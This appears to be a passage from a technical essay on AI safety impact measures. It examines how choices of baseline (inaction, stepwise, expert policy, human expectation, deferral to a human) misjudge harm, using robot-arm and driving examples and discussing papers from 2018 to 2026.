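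Making the time steps shorter doesn't solve the problem if zero torque still counts as inaction. After a thousandth of a second, the glass is intact whatever the arm does, so a direct comparison finds no difference. Detecting a throw then requires rollouts, in which the arm goes slack after its latest action. The glass breaks in both rollouts whether the arm has just held it or thrown it, so throwing it is still unpenalized. If any change counts, the arm is penalized for actions that keep the glass safe when the arm goes slack, such as releasing it on the table.

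Lindner and colleagues criticise inaction rollouts for a related reason. An agent may need to jump, but in the rollout it can't do anything after take-off, so the penalty treats every jump as if the agent would not land it. They suggest that the rollout from the actual state could follow the agent's current policy instead. This would help with the landing but not with the glass, because the agent's policy would keep holding the glass up while the slack arm in the baseline would drop it. A measure that counts any change could then penalise the arm 10 points at every step, a thousand times a second.

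### A hand under the arm

Position hold fails in a different case, when the arm is already pressing a person's hand against a table and its set position is slightly below the hand, so the arm keeps pressing. The hand's condition was 1 before the accident, is now 0.8, and falls by 0.1 for each further second of pressure.

In the stepwise baseline, the arm holds its position, so the hand's condition falls to 0.7 over the next second. If the arm actually keeps pressing, the result is also 0.7 and the penalty is zero. If it lifts off, the hand stays at 0.8. The penalty is then still zero under the measure that counts only losses, but 10 × 0.1 = 1 point under the measure that counts any change.

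Rollouts may penalize the arm for the whole injury when it first comes down on the hand, as they penalize the shopping agent when it opens the door. Continuing to press after that adds no further penalty. If the person put their hand under an arm that was already moving down, and the model didn't predict this, the arm may never be penalized for the injury.

Zero torque would be the better baseline here because a person can lift a slack arm off their hand, as in the trapped-hand example in the section on emergency stops. If they do so at once, the hand's condition in the baseline stays at 0.8, and an arm that keeps pressing gets a 1-point penalty for each further second.

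### Unconscious drivers and cars in garages

Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem for a car in their 2018 paper. If an agent is driving on a winding road, a no-op at any point leads to a crash. The agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out the opposite fault, that a driving agent that compares its behavior with a baseline in which it has just stopped acting may treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action. They call the choice of a baseline for training an unsolved problem.

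On a straight road, doing nothing can be just as dangerous. Victoria Krakovna's 2020 forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* describes a car that keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. The car is approaching a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it first accelerates. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so driving through the light adds no penalty, while stopping probably would. If the comparison instead starts before the car sets off, the car stays parked and the pedestrian is unhurt in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to stop.

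Lindner and colleagues (2021) call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem and consider the stepwise baseline especially risky. They add that measuring inaction from the start doesn't always help. If the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed, the car is already moving in the starting state.

Two years later, Naiff and Goel's review of this research, *Low-impact agency* (2023), still listed the car in a bend as a problem for the stepwise baseline. It extended the objection to any task that takes a sequence of actions and becomes harmful if interrupted.

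#### Does a harmful default matter?

One reply is that a baseline doesn't have to be safe. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline represents what happens by default, and that the agent doesn't cause the bad outcomes in it. The baseline is meant to exclude those outcomes from the penalty so that the agent doesn't interfere with them.

This works for the sushi, which the person would eat whether or not the agent existed, but not for the glass, which is in danger only because the arm picked it up. If the comparison starts before the arm picks it up, the glass is on a shelf in the baseline and has a value of 1. The agent then loses 10 points for throwing it, even if inaction means zero torque, as long as the slack arm wouldn't hit the shelf.

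Two researchers made a similar point in a forum discussion of a driver's impact on other people. One objected that the stepwise baseline compares drivers with people who have fallen unconscious at the wheel. By that standard, normal driving has an enormous impact because it constantly prevents a pile-up. The other replied that a baseline of inaction from the start would compare drivers with people who had never left the garage.

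The first researcher found two problems with using a car left in the garage as the baseline. It is unclear when a person's period of inaction should begin, whereas a simulated agent has an obvious starting point. And if nobody ever leaves the garage, the baseline roads are always empty, so every driver counts as affecting the others merely by being in their way.

A robot that works for years has a similar problem, because after a year its garage baseline is a prediction of how the building would look if the robot had never arrived. Small differences can grow until the prediction is worthless. In SafeLife, a grid world whose patterns grow and die by themselves, Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare two sets of 1,000 states, one with the agent's actions and one without. They use this to test agents, not to train them.

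An old baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo old changes. Naiff and Goel warn that undoing them may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that rely on them. They suggest a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. A shopping agent would then have a reason to close the door behind it, but not to reverse something it did last year. But if the period begins while the arm is holding the glass, the designer still has to decide whether inaction means dropping it.

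### Proposed replacements

#### Following the road

Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better form of inaction for the car. The coffee then stays in its cup in the baseline, so spilling it incurs a penalty. But they acknowledge that it is hard to define such a baseline without reference to the task.

At the red light, a baseline that only follows the lane would still hit the pedestrian. If it also stops at lights, gives way and keeps its distance, it is nearly a complete driver. The designer would have to build that driver first, and the penalty would then compare the agent's choices with that driver's.

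#### A safe policy written by experts

Lindner and colleagues consider a more general baseline, a safe policy written by experts. Engineers have already done much of the work of writing one for machines with fallback controllers. For example, a car that can pull over by itself could use that manoeuvre as its baseline.

Pulling over would be an odd baseline for ordinary driving. A car that keeps going at 60 km/h for ten minutes ends up 10 km from where it would have pulled over. A measure that counts any change might penalize most of the useful things the car did in that time. The designer would then have to lower the penalty's weight, β, to compensate, which would also weaken the penalty for real damage.

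Using a safe policy as the baseline can also make the agent responsible for events it didn't cause. Suppose a cat knocks a second glass off a shelf, and the expert's policy would catch it. The glass has a value of 1 in the baseline, so an arm that carries on with its own task loses 10 points. Some designers might want that, but it gives the agent a reason to intervene in other people's affairs, which the inaction baseline was meant to prevent.

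For an arm, the expert's policy could be to hold position but let go when the contact force exceeds a limit. This would protect the glass and free the hand. But it would also release a part that the arm was meant to press into place while glue set, so the expert would need to know about the glue.

#### A simpler learned policy

A commenter on Vika's post suggests training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, so that the baseline reflects what normally happens. Experts wouldn't have to write the policy by hand, but its behavior would depend on the training data. The policies in the kitchen tests, for example, started unrequested tasks when they had no instruction. If such a policy were the baseline, an arm that correctly stayed still would be penalized for not doing the unrequested task.

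#### What people expected

The researcher who raised the unconscious-driver objection proposed comparing an agent's behavior with what people expected it to do. People expect other drivers to drive normally, so by this measure normal driving has almost no impact and falling unconscious at the wheel has a large one.

This baseline also handles both arm examples, because people expect an arm to keep hold of a glass but let go of a hand. None of the other proposals gets both cases right without a separate rule for each.

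The weakness of this baseline is that somebody has to find out what people expect. The other researcher replied that expectations are subjective and hard to elicit, and that a person may not have a single clear one. The proposer agreed that there is no obvious way to code the baseline, and had offered it to describe what people find impactful, without claiming that it would make a good penalty. Expectations can also adapt to bad behaviour. If an arm drops one glass a day, the people around it will come to expect that, and the breakages will no longer count as impact.

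#### Always deferring to a human

A designer could also use Kosoy's baseline for the penalty, in which the agent hands every decision to a human. A competent person would put the glass down and release the hand, so this baseline is sensible in both cases if the person can act in time.

Deferring to a human still requires a physical default for the moments before and between the person's commands. The slack arm drops the glass in 0.36 seconds, so if a person needs a second to notice that the arm is waiting and take the controls, the glass will already be broken. Something has to hold the arm up until then, just as a lane-keeping car has to keep driving while it waits for its driver. Even after the handover, no person can choose joint torques a thousand times a second. They would move a joystick, and a controller would turn its position into torques.

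### Baseline actions in 2026

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still assumes a baseline action that causes no loss in any state. In text games without a no-op, the baseline is whichever available action breaks the fewest ethical rules.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* avoids having to choose an action that counts as doing nothing. Its mathematical model has one set of rules for how the world changes after each of the agent's actions, and another for how it changes if nobody deploys the agent. The value of the world under the second set of rules is the threshold between benefit and harm. Another, usually much lower value represents a world that has nothing to do with what people want. The closer an agent's performance is to this lower value, the more catastrophic it is. In the paper's grid-world example, the two values are about 7.8 and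 0, so a result of 3.9 would be about halfway to catastrophe.

Separate rules suit a machine that has to hold itself up, because they don't require any motor command to represent the agent's absence. But someone still has to write them and decide what the agent's absence means. If nobody deploys the agent, the arm might have its brakes on, be running an older program, or still be in the manufacturer's warehouse. The glass is safe in all three cases, but only an arm running an older program could help a person who needs a heavy pan lifted.

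The paper also considers but rejects a baseline agent that acts at random, because random actions are nearly harmless in some environments and very harmful in others. An arm without gravity compensation would be one of the harmful cases, because random torques that are as likely to push up as down average out to zero, and the arm would fall much as if no torque were applied.

Neither 2026 paper covers physical control. Overman and Bayati test their method on code, text games and a grid world. The examples in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* are a grid world and Minecraft, which has an action for doing nothing.
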